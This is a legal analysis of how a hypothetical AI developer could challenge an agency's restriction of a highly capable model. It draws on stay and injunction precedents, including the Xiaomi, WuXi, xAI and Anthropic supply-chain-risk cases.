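Winning on any of these grounds may bring only a short reprieve. Kennelly made this point about his own order on Burma, which required the government to reconsider its decision but did not dictate the result. An agency that had failed to show D the evidence could hand it over, allow two weeks for a reply and make the same finding again. A win on the meaning of "automate" would last longer, because the agency could not fix the problem by adding a procedural step.

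### A dispute over test results

Suppose the agency's testers found that M completed 62 percent of a set of research tasks on its own, above a threshold of 60 percent, while D's engineers measured 55 percent. D says the testers allowed M too many attempts, and the agency says D allowed too few. To choose between them, a judge would need expert evidence on how people use such models, and would be unlikely to feel confident after a few weeks.

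Precedent also favors the agency. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain nuclear wastes, once in permanent storage, would release nothing harmful into the environment. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption even though nobody could be sure it was true. It said a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science." Whether M will speed up AI research is that kind of prediction, particularly if the statute lets the agency act on what it expects from future models.

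The precedent has limits. The Court deferred partly because the Commission had openly considered the uncertainty and had used cautious figures elsewhere in its analysis. The Court also distinguished scientific predictions from simple findings of fact, so deference would not protect a finding if the agency had tested an older version of M by mistake. And a new AI office with few technical staff might have trouble claiming the expertise that deference depends on.

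Later the same month, the Court decided *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which is D's best precedent on technical questions. The government had dropped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts because it no longer believed the belts would work, but it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court held that an agency acts unlawfully if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or if its explanation contradicts the evidence. A judge can apply this test to a technical decision without redoing the science. D would do better to argue that the agency never answered D's objection about the number of attempts than to argue that 55 percent is the right score.

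*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows that such an argument can win at the interim stage. The Environmental Protection Agency had designed a plan to reduce ozone pollution from 23 states, based on calculations of which controls were worth their cost. Courts then blocked the agency decisions that the plan depended on in 12 of those states. Commenters had asked whether the calculations would still hold if fewer states took part, and the Supreme Court thought the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. By five votes to four, it stayed the plan's enforcement against the companies and states that had asked for relief. The majority found strong arguments about harm on both sides, so the decision depended on who was likely to win the case.

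That last step would be harder for D, because a court might not see D's lost sales as comparable to the danger the agency describes. D would also need to have raised its objection while the agency was still deciding. Even so, *Ohio v. EPA* gives the agency a strong reason to answer each serious technical objection in writing before it restricts M.

### How a thin record affects each side

An agency that acts quickly may have little more than a test report and a two-page order to support its decision. This can help D, because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) that judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. If the order about M does not explain why the agency allowed 20 attempts at each task, government lawyers cannot supply the reason at the hearing.

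The same shortage of evidence can hurt D, which under *Winter* must make a "clear showing" that it deserves relief. Suppose D suspects that the testers gave M hints, but the logs are classified and nobody has yet filed them with the court. D may be right and still have no way to show that it is likely to win. A judge who cannot follow the technical dispute may also prefer to leave the finding in place until there is time to study the dispute.

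The agency can do more to fill gaps in its evidence about harm. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court criticized the lower courts for failing to defer to senior officers' "specific, predictive judgments" about how an injunction would affect naval training. The officers gave those judgments in sworn statements for the lawsuit, and officials could file similar statements about what might happen if D released M. *Chenery* would stop the agency from using them to supply a missing reason for the finding, but a judge could still rely on them when weighing the harms.

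Judges who have to decide quickly may also miss or misread parts of a long record. Justice Barrett, dissenting in *Ohio v. EPA*, objected that the majority had granted emergency relief in a highly technical case without fully engaging with a voluminous record. The majority opinion, as first published, referred to nitrous oxide (laughing gas) instead of nitrogen oxides, the pollutants at issue. The Court corrected the error, which had not affected its reasoning, but a similar mistake about how testers had measured M's abilities could affect the result.

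## When lost business counts as irreparable harm

D cannot get a stay, however strong its legal argument, unless it shows that it will probably suffer irreparable harm before judgment. Most of D's harm will be lost business. Courts do not usually treat lost business as irreparable, because the losing side can pay for it afterward, but the federal government seldom has to pay.

### The ordinary rule

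The D.C. Circuit set out the ordinary rule in *Wisconsin Gas Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1985). The Commission (FERC) had struck out contract terms that made pipeline customers pay for a minimum amount of gas even if they did not take it. Three pipeline companies asked the court to suspend the change. They predicted that customers would buy less and that the companies would have to pay their own suppliers for gas they could not resell.

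The judges refused, saying that an injury must be "both certain and great" and so close that the company needs immediate help. The company must prove that the harm has happened before and is likely to happen again, or that it is certain to happen soon, and that it results directly from the order the company wants suspended. The pipelines had offered a chain of predictions without evidence for the first step, and one of them admitted that a customer was taking more gas than its contract required. The judges thought the motions so weak that they called them an abuse of the judicial process.

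They also held that a recoverable financial loss counts as irreparable harm only if it threatens the existence of the business. Four months without M would probably not bankrupt a leading AI developer, so D must show that it could not recover the money.

### Money the government will not repay

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the federal government for money unless it has consented. The APA lets companies challenge agency actions in court but does not let them claim damages. If D wins after four months, the court can lift the ban on M but cannot order the agency to pay for the sales D missed.

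The D.C. Circuit stayed an order of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) because of this kind of loss in *In re NTE Connecticut, LLC* (2022). FERC had cancelled a planned power plant's right to supply the New England grid because it thought the plant would open too late. This shut the developer out of an auction on February 7, where it was guaranteed another year of supply rights at a price fixed in 2019. FERC refused to suspend its order, reasoning that economic loss is not irreparable harm, but the court suspended it three days before the auction. Judge Rao explained that other generators would have taken the rights, that FERC does not generally rerun auctions, and that the developer had no apparent way to recover the "millions of dollars" at stake. Judge Wilkins dissented, but only because he thought FERC had explained its decision well enough.

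The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), when it let a judgment against the federal ban on evictions take effect. It found that landlords risked irreparable harm because they were losing rent "with no guarantee of eventual recovery." The precedent fits D imperfectly. The landlords might not recover the rent because their tenants might be unable to pay it, not because of the government's immunity. The Court also noted that many landlords had modest means.

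District judges in Washington, D.C., require a loss to be significant as well as unrecoverable. Otherwise, almost every company that sued a federal agency could show irreparable harm, and the judges have often pointed out that even a $1 loss would qualify. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, is less demanding. In *Restaurant Law Center v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2023), it required only that the unrecoverable cost of obeying a rule be more than trivial. That approach would help D most with the security duties, since D could show what it was spending on them.

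### The Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies

Several technology companies have won injunctions against an official label by proving commercial harm. In January 2021 the Department of Defense designated Xiaomi, then the world's third-largest smartphone maker, a "Communist Chinese military company." An executive order would bar Americans from buying its shares from March 15. The department's two-page explanation rested on an award Xiaomi's chief executive had received from a Chinese ministry and the company's plans to invest in 5G and artificial intelligence.

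In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the restrictions three days before they were due to begin. He found that the department had not connected its two facts to its conclusion and lacked substantial evidence, and that Xiaomi did not meet the statutory definition. He also doubted that national security was at stake, because the department had left the power unused for almost 20 years and could not identify any technology that Xiaomi had transferred to the Chinese government.

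Two days later the Treasury announced that the investment ban would not apply to Xiaomi unless the court ordered otherwise, as the law firm Debevoise reported in *Recent Developments in the CCMC Designations of Xiaomi Corporation and Luokung Technology* (2021). In May the government agreed to drop the designation.

Contreras granted a second injunction that month in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. Department of Defense* (2021), again three days before an investment ban was due to take effect. Luokung, a mapping company listed on Nasdaq, had argued that Americans had supplied $100 million of the $190 million it had raised since listing, according to the law firm Willkie (2021). Nasdaq then withdrew its decision to delist Luokung, and the shares rose by nearly 20 percent, the South China Morning Post reported. Luokung dropped its lawsuit in June, after a new executive order allowed Americans to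 buy its shares again (Law360, 2021).

The department also keeps a newer list of Chinese military companies. Congress has gradually attached serious consequences to being on it, including a ban on contracts with the department. In June 2026 the department added WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that researches and manufactures drugs for other firms. Chief Judge James Boasberg enjoined the designation on August 7 in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), because the department had probably misread its own sources. For example, it had treated a stake in an investment fund as a stake in WuXi. The department took WuXi off the list in November but reserved the right to put it back, according to Zhang (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

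Other companies have had less success. A drone maker lost its challenge in the district court, and in August 2026 the D.C. Circuit overturned only part of that decision, finding that the department had given no public rationale (Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*). That was a final ruling on lawfulness, so it did not depend on irreparable harm.

These cases are good evidence of what counts as commercial harm, but the companies also had unusually strong legal arguments. D would have a harder time if the agency had tested M carefully and explained the result.

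### How large the loss must be

The government argued that WuXi's losses were too small to matter to a company with $6.7 billion in annual revenue. Boasberg replied that a court may consider a loss as a share of revenue but does not have to. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit had accepted $15.3 million in lost sales as irreparable harm to Alcresta Therapeutics without calculating the percentage. It reversed a district judge who had said that a loss could be judged only against the company's overall finances.

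The government relied on two 2012 decisions that compared losses with total revenue. In one, airlines objected to federal support for their foreign competitors. In the other, the drug distributor Cardinal Health challenged the suspension of one of its facilities. The judges had no reliable estimate of the losses in either case, so they assumed generous figures and found that even those were too small a share of revenue to count as irreparable harm. For Cardinal Health, the judge used the $1 billion in annual sales that the company had reportedly lost during earlier suspensions of three facilities.

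D should therefore give the judge a documented figure. Its claimed $2 billion would easily be large enough if customers' orders supported it. If the figure came only from a forecast, the judge might compare it with everything D earns, and a very large developer could fail that test.

### The losses D could claim

D's most obvious loss is the revenue M would have earned during the four months. The power plant's developer in *NTE* had a guaranteed right to its income, while D would be claiming sales it had not yet made. D could support that claim with signed orders for M, payments from customers who had tested it, or the sales record of its previous model. A general forecast of demand for AI would be more like the pipelines' predictions. The judge would also want to know how much of the revenue D would lose permanently. A customer who buys a year's access in June instead of February pays the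 same amount later, but D would never collect that customer's fees for February to May if it charged by the month.

Cancelled contracts are easier to prove. Within ten days of WuXi's listing, many of its customers had asked about the designation. Soon afterward, one American customer paused all work with the company and another paused its joint projects. Two ended or moved their programs, saying they needed to protect their government funding. One supplier stopped shipments, citing the designation in writing. WuXi kept updating its evidence as more customers left. The government called the harm speculative because the most serious restrictions on WuXi's customers would not apply until another agency acted. Boasberg disagreed because customers were already leaving in anticipation. D could make the same argument if its customers abandoned M because they expected the finding to lead to further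 restrictions.

The government also pointed out that some customers had promised only to "wait and see," so they might return if WuXi won. Boasberg thought most of the lost work would not come back. A drug company that changes manufacturers may have to validate its processes again and make new filings with the Food and Drug Administration, and it is unlikely to do that twice. D would have more trouble showing that its customers would not return, because many businesses can switch between AI models with modest changes to their software. The agency could argue that customers would come back as easily as they had left. D would need statements from customers who had signed long contracts with a competitor or rebuilt their systems around its model.

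Damage to reputation often counts as irreparable because it is hard to measure in money. In 1962 the D.C. Circuit found such harm when the government made a meat company label its product "imitation ham." Contreras thought it far worse to label Xiaomi as a company that helps threaten the United States. He also had evidence of complaints from business partners and of a rumor that an American technology company would stop supporting Xiaomi's phones. Courts still want corroboration of the harm. D's claim would be weaker than Xiaomi's because a finding that M is extremely capable does not accuse D of wrongdoing and might attract customers. A finding that also criticized D's safeguards would do more damage. In 2026 Anthropic persuaded one judge that its designation as a supply chain risk was causing irreparable harm (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). Law360 reported that the D.C.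 Circuit ruled against the company in its other case in September.

D will also say that it is losing its lead over rivals. Contreras accepted that Xiaomi's lost contracts would gradually reduce its market share, but he relied on contracts that customers had already ended. D would have to name a competitor with a comparable model and show that customers were choosing it. The agency could answer that the same threshold applies to everyone, so a rival that caught up with M would face the same ban. It could add that D can still use M internally. If M is mainly valuable for automating research, D might extend its technical lead during the months when it cannot sell M.

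The reporting duties could force D to reveal trade secrets, such as how it trained M. If those secrets became public, the harm would be irreversible. But if D had to disclose them only to the agency, the judge might think a leak too speculative, since federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, also poses a difficulty for D. The Supreme Court held that a company could not get an injunction against a lawfully authorized taking of its trade secrets when it could sue the government for compensation later. D would reply that the agency had no lawful authority to demand its secrets.

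Companies sometimes lose such arguments even against private opponents. In *Revenue Management Solutions, LLC v. Commerce Bank* (2026), a software company accused a bank of using its trade secrets to develop a similar product. The district court refused a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown irreparable harm.

Losing staff or recruits can count if the company can connect the loss to the government's action. Two senior candidates turned down jobs at Xiaomi because of the designation, and a finance executive resigned because it would affect his pay in shares. Contreras accepted this evidence. D would need similar examples, because a general fear of losing researchers who prefer to work on models they can release would probably be too vague.

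Xiaomi's evidence about investors was just as specific. It had raised a third of its 2020 financing in the United States, so it would have to replace roughly $1.5 billion a year. Its shares had also fallen 9.5 percent while those of similar companies rose, a loss of about $10 billion in market value. But share prices can recover. By August 11, four days after Boasberg's order, WuXi's Shanghai shares had risen nearly 83 percent from their June low, according to Yicai's *WuXi AppTec Rises After Judge Blocks US From Labeling Biotech Firm* (2026). Boasberg had relied on lost customers and damaged relationships, which were better evidence of permanent harm. A ban on releasing M would not stop anyone from investing in D, so D would have to show that an investor had withdrawn or demanded worse terms.

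### Short product lives and fast growth

If D replaces its best model every five months, a four-month ban covers most of the time in which D can charge the highest price for M. D could compare itself to the power plant's developer, which would have missed a one-time auction. The argument would be strongest if D could show from past models how quickly revenue falls once a better one appears.

The agency might respond that a short product life also limits the harm, because D can soon sell M's successor instead. That response works only if the successor is unrestricted, and a more capable model would probably cross the threshold too. But D could not rely heavily on that possibility, because until the agency acted against the successor, the loss would be the kind of future harm that the court in *Wisconsin Gas* refused to consider. D's best course is to claim only its losses on M and explain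 why four months matter so much for that product.

Short product lives also make it harder for the government to argue that a quick final judgment would make interim relief unnecessary. In another case in July 2026, Boasberg had found no irreparable harm because the plaintiff's extra accounting work was months away and he would probably decide the case first. By contrast, WuXi was losing customers every day, and D would lose sales from the day of the ban.

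Fast growth can also make the harm harder to prove. Suppose D's revenue from its other models rises by 40 percent while M is banned. The agency will say that a company growing this fast cannot be suffering great harm. But the harm is the gap between what D earned and what it would have earned if it had released M, and that gap can be billions of dollars even while D grows quickly. Xiaomi compared its share price with those of similar companies to separate the effect of its designation from that of the market as a whole. D could compare its growth with that of competitors, or compare customers who wanted M with those who did not. Without such a comparison, a judge would have only D's word that it would have grown faster with M.

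### Waiting too long to sue

A company that delays asking for emergency relief can weaken its case for getting it. On May 7, 2026, Minnesota's governor signed a law against "nudification," the use of AI to make realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts. The law was due to take effect on August 1. The AI company xAI, whose Grok chatbot can edit photographs, did not ask for an order against the law until July 29. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) refused a temporary restraining order two days later, saying that the delay suggested the harm was not immediate.

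Judge Donovan Frank then denied a preliminary injunction on September 4. According to a summary of *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* by AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks lawsuits over state AI laws, the delay was his main reason. He also found no irreparable harm and thought the balance of harms strongly favored the state. xAI had warned of penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, but it had changed Grok after the law took effect, which Frank took into account (eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*). He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

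In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), Mike Masnick criticized the first ruling. He thought xAI had been foolish to wait, but pointed out that companies often sue just before a law takes effect and that the potential fines were enormous. His point about the fines is a good one, because a $500,000 penalty is just as large after a delay, even if the delay may suggest that the company does not expect much harm.

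xAI did better on appeal. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit blocked enforcement of the law against the company while the appeal continues, in a one-sentence order without reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). The judges may have disagreed with Frank about the delay, or they may have thought the free-speech argument strong enough to outweigh it. Courts generally treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm, so xAI did not have to depend on lost revenue. D could not count on the same treatment if its case rested only on the APA.

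Despite the appeal order, delay can still count against a party seeking an injunction in the Eighth Circuit. In February 2026 the same court upheld the denial of an injunction to a state legislator who had challenged Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. She had waited 16 months after the law passed, which undercut her claim of urgency (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)).

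The companies that challenged the Pentagon's lists moved faster:

| Company | Time from the government's action to the motion | Time from the motion to the district court's ruling | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 34 days | 23 days | Injunction granted |
| WuXi | 21 days | 39 days | Injunction granted |
| xAI | 83 days from signature of the law | 37 days | Injunction denied, then granted during the appeal |

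D will probably know that the agency is testing M, so it could prepare its evidence of harm before the agency decides and file within days. TikTok filed quickly in 2020, when the government moved to restrict its app. It requested an injunction five days after suing and won one against the restriction due to take effect first (*TikTok Inc. v. Trump*). If D first has to ask the agency for a stay, it should give the agency a short deadline to answer and tell the court why it waited.

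D might also have to explain why it did not challenge the threshold when the agency published it, perhaps a year before the finding about M. D could say that the threshold caused it no harm until the agency applied it. That would be convincing if nobody knew at the time of publication whether M would cross the threshold, but less convincing if D's own tests had shown for months that it would.

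## One company, two courts, opposite answers: Anthropic and the Department of War

On March 4, 2026, the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in two letters the company received that day. Anthropic sued in two courts five days later because the letters relied on different statutes, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under one of them. By April 8, a trial judge in San Francisco had suspended one designation and three appeals judges in Washington had refused to suspend the other.

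The designations were about whether the military could trust Anthropic as a supplier and did not depend on any capability threshold for its models. But Anthropic was in much the same position as D would be. It asked for interim relief from a federal finding that was costing it business, and the government answered that national security was at stake.

### Why the Department designated Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. The Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign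 intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without human involvement.

In the fall of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later held it against the government that these threats contradicted each other, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused on February 26.

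The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both men acted through social media posts that cited no statute. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. The Department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

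### Two statutes and two routes to court

One letter relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which Congress passed because it feared suppliers might plant malicious code or parts in military technology. The statute lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from certain sensitive computer systems to reduce the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. He must first determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic challenged this designation in the district court under the APA, together with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

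The other letter relied on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on the government's technology purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas explained that law in September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law's definition of supply chain risk covers "any person," not only an adversary, and includes the risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. An agency head must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before deciding to exclude it, but can delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Under 41 U.S.C. 1327, the supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court can review the exclusion.

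| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Government actions under review | Designation under section 3252, Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors | Exclusion under section 4713 |
| Interim ruling | March 26: injunction and stay granted, 17 days after the motion | April 8: stay refused, 28 days after the motion |
| Final ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |

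Because the two designations overlapped, Anthropic had to defeat both before it could work for the Department again. D would have the same difficulty if one agency restricted M under a new AI statute and the Commerce Department also restricted it under export law.

### The injunction in San Francisco

Lin ruled two days after the hearing. She found Anthropic likely to win on its free speech, due process and APA claims, because the government appeared to have punished the company for criticizing it in public. Everyone agreed that the Department could stop using Claude and buy from somebody else, but in her view the government had gone far beyond that.

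Much of the evidence against the government came from its own officials and its lawyer. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led many of the contract talks, wrote the memo justifying the designation. He warned that Anthropic could use privileged access to tamper with Claude, and he counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Anthropic replied in sworn statements that it could not access or alter Claude once the model was running on the government's classified systems. Michael did not dispute them, and the government's lawyer told Lin that he knew of no such access.

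The lawyer also conceded that Hegseth's ban on contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all," yet the government would not agree to an order against it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close." Lin found it hard to believe that Michael was writing to a company he considered an unacceptable threat. She also faulted the Department's procedure, because nothing in its files discussed less intrusive measures and Michael's office had prepared a risk assessment that the Department's regulations assigned to a different under secretary.

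Lin found irreparable harm partly because of the constitutional violations themselves, and she did not require Anthropic to prove that it had stopped speaking out. She also had evidence that Anthropic had lost three deals worth more than $180 million in total, and the company projected losses of hundreds of millions to several billion dollars. Over 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract. An outside brief called the government's measures "attempted corporate murder." Lin did not go that far, but she thought the measures would cripple the company.

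In the *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's order and the Department from enforcing the designation or Hegseth's ban. She also stayed the effective date of the designation and the ban under section 705, although both had taken effect weeks earlier. D could cite this as a recent example of a court suspending a finding already in force.

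She set the bond at $100. A bond is meant to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong, so the figure suggests she thought the government had little to lose. A judge in D's case could hardly assume that, and a larger bond would not help much, since D's money could not undo a catastrophe.

Lin delayed the order for seven days to give the government time to appeal. The government filed its notice of appeal on the seventh day, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). D's agency would want a similar delay if D planned to publish M's weights. D would lose a week of sales, but the agency would have a chance to go to a higher court before the release.

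### The refusal in Washington

Thirteen days after Lin's ruling, Katsas and Judges Karen Henderson and Neomi Rao refused Anthropic's other request in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Their unsigned statement records no dissent. They thought the case raised "novel and difficult questions," such as what counts as a supply chain risk, and found little precedent to help answer them. They left those questions for later because Anthropic had not shown that the balance of equities favored it.

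The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. Unlike Lin, they saw even the constitutional injuries as mainly financial. They reasoned that a hearing before the designation would have mattered to Anthropic only as a way to keep its contracts, and that the company had not shown it was speaking less because of the dispute. The remaining harm was lost revenue, which they accepted as irreparable under *NTE*, the power plant case.

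The judges were less sure how much revenue was at stake, partly because of Anthropic's own statements. On March 5, Amodei had publicly assured customers that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of them. He had also told employees that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app had reached second place in the App Store. The judges also cited a news article suggesting that the refusal might have been worth more to Anthropic than the $200 million it gave up. They acknowledged that the losses could be significant if other agencies copied the Department, but described them as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

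The judges weighed that risk against the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during an active conflict. They said a stay would force the Department to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services." The Department depended on Anthropic for updates to Claude, which came with safeguards against uses the company considered harmful. The two had recently disagreed about whether the existing terms allowed certain military operations, and relations had become so bad that Amodei had accused the Department of lying. The judges said they did not lightly override the Department's judgment on national security.

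Anthropic did get the faster schedule it had requested as an alternative. The judges agreed that it had raised substantial challenges and set the hearing for May 19. But the final ruling still came 200 days after the first petition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a page that reproduces the docket, shows what happened after the hearing. Two days later, the court asked for more briefs. In June the Department sent Anthropic its decision on whether to reconsider the designation. The court then combined the case with a second petition from the company and ordered another round of briefs, which ended in August. If D's case took as long, M might no longer be worth releasing.

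### Whether section 1327(b) allows a stay

The government had also suggested that section 1327(b) left the D.C. Circuit without power to grant a stay. In a footnote to the April statement, the judges said they did not need to decide this because they were denying the stay anyway.

Katsas summarized section 1327 in September and mentioned the deadline, the choice of court and the bar on other review, but no rule about stays. If Congress was silent, the presumption from *Scripps-Howard* favors the company. The government might reply that Congress was not silent, because it barred all review of these exclusions except a petition under section 1327(b), and a stay is a further kind of relief. That reply seems weak, because the Supreme Court regarded a stay as part of review. But the question remains open, and the parties would probably have to argue it again if Congress copied section 1327 into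 an AI statute.

In April, the D.C. Circuit also questioned whether the provision covered Hegseth's determination. Congress allowed petitions against a "covered procurement action," such as barring contracts with a supplier, and the judges asked whether the determination was such an action or only permitted the Department to take one later. They evidently concluded that they could hear the case, because they decided it on the merits in September. But D could run into the same problem if an AI statute allowed review of a "restriction" on a model and the agency issued its finding some weeks before the restriction. D's customers might leave during those weeks, before D had a right to sue.

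### Why the interim rulings differed

The courts reached different answers partly because they were reviewing different things. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and a threat to every company that worked with the military. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Department's decision about its own supply chain, and it noted that contractors could still use Claude in their work for other customers. Anthropic's harm therefore looked smaller to the D.C. Circuit than to Lin, and the military's interest looked larger.

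The courts also disagreed about what relief would force the government to do. Lin stated in her order that the Department did not have to use Claude and could move to another supplier by lawful means. The D.C. Circuit assumed that a stay would tie the Department to Anthropic for longer. That assumption is questionable, because suspending the exclusion would have removed a legal barrier to using Claude but would not by itself have created a duty to use it. A stay would still have burdened the Department, which would have had to let its contractors use Claude on military work or find another lawful way to stop them.

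The D.C. Circuit did not discuss whether a limited stay would have addressed its concern. D should propose a limited stay from the start. For example, D could ask for permission to sell access to M through its own servers while promising not to publish the weights.

If D's claims rested only on the APA, the disagreement over constitutional harm would not matter to its case. D would have to rely on lost business to show irreparable harm, which the D.C. Circuit accepted but gave little weight.

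Finally, Lin examined the evidence for the designation before she weighed the harms, while the D.C. Circuit did not. She treated it as undisputed that Anthropic could not alter Claude after delivery. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit told the parties to address in their briefs whether Anthropic could do so.

An early look at the merits might not have changed the result in Washington. Henderson, who later became Anthropic's strongest supporter on the panel, recorded no objection to the April refusal. At the May hearing she said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She may not have held that view in April, but a judge can consistently think that a finding is unlawful and that it should stay in force until the court finishes its review.

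### How the two cases ended

On August 27, Lin granted summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, on most of Anthropic's claims. By then the government had filed its full administrative record, which Lin called "slim." The entire rationale came from a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. The government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining claim was that the Department could not trust Anthropic, which Lin thought rested mainly on the company's criticism of the government. She vacated the designation instead of leaving it in force while the Department tried again.

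Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses of it. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao had seemed sympathetic to a similar argument, suggesting that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust might be reason enough for the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

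The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25. Katsas wrote in the opinion that the Department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and more than once those restrictions had stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over a military operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. On this theory, it hardly mattered whether Anthropic could access a model after delivery, because the restrictions were already trained in.

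Lin had been unimpressed by evidence of this type. She noted that when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to solve the problem.

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. Lin thought that an "adversary" who may "sabotage" a system acts covertly, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Katsas applied section 4713, which more broadly covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Henderson still concluded that section 4713 did not authorize the exclusion. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*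 (CCIA, 2026), from a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, calls the decision troubling, partly because it creates uncertainty for contractors.

On due process, Lin held that the Department should have heard Anthropic before acting, since the Department had shown no urgency. Katsas thought the Department did enough by promptly notifying the company and then giving it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. Katsas's view would hurt D if its agency banned M first and heard objections later.

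The courts disagreed most directly about the government's motive, though both reasoned from the same events. Lin thought the government acted because Anthropic took the argument to the press, since the Department had praised the company even while it restricted military uses of Claude. Katsas noted that the Department had kept doing business with Anthropic throughout its campaigning for AI safety. In the passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces, he concluded that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

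Both explanations fit the dates. Lin's explanation better accounts for the government's attempt to cut Anthropic off from customers that had nothing to do with the military, since doing so would not have solved a disagreement about a contract. Katsas's is more plausible for the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit was reviewing.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels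 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). If Anthropic wins, it will have spent more than nine months under an unlawful exclusion.

### What would carry over to a finding about M

The strongest reason for the refusal in Washington would not apply to D's agency, because the agency would be a regulator and the Department was a customer. Suspending the finding about M would not make anyone buy or rely on M, so the agency could not object that it was being made to accept an unwanted supplier.

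It also removes much of what made relief easy to grant in San Francisco. Lin could protect Anthropic with little harm to the military because the Department could stop using Claude. The agency in D's case could not protect the public by declining to use M, because if M was as dangerous as the agency said, the danger would come from D's other customers or from people who stole the model.

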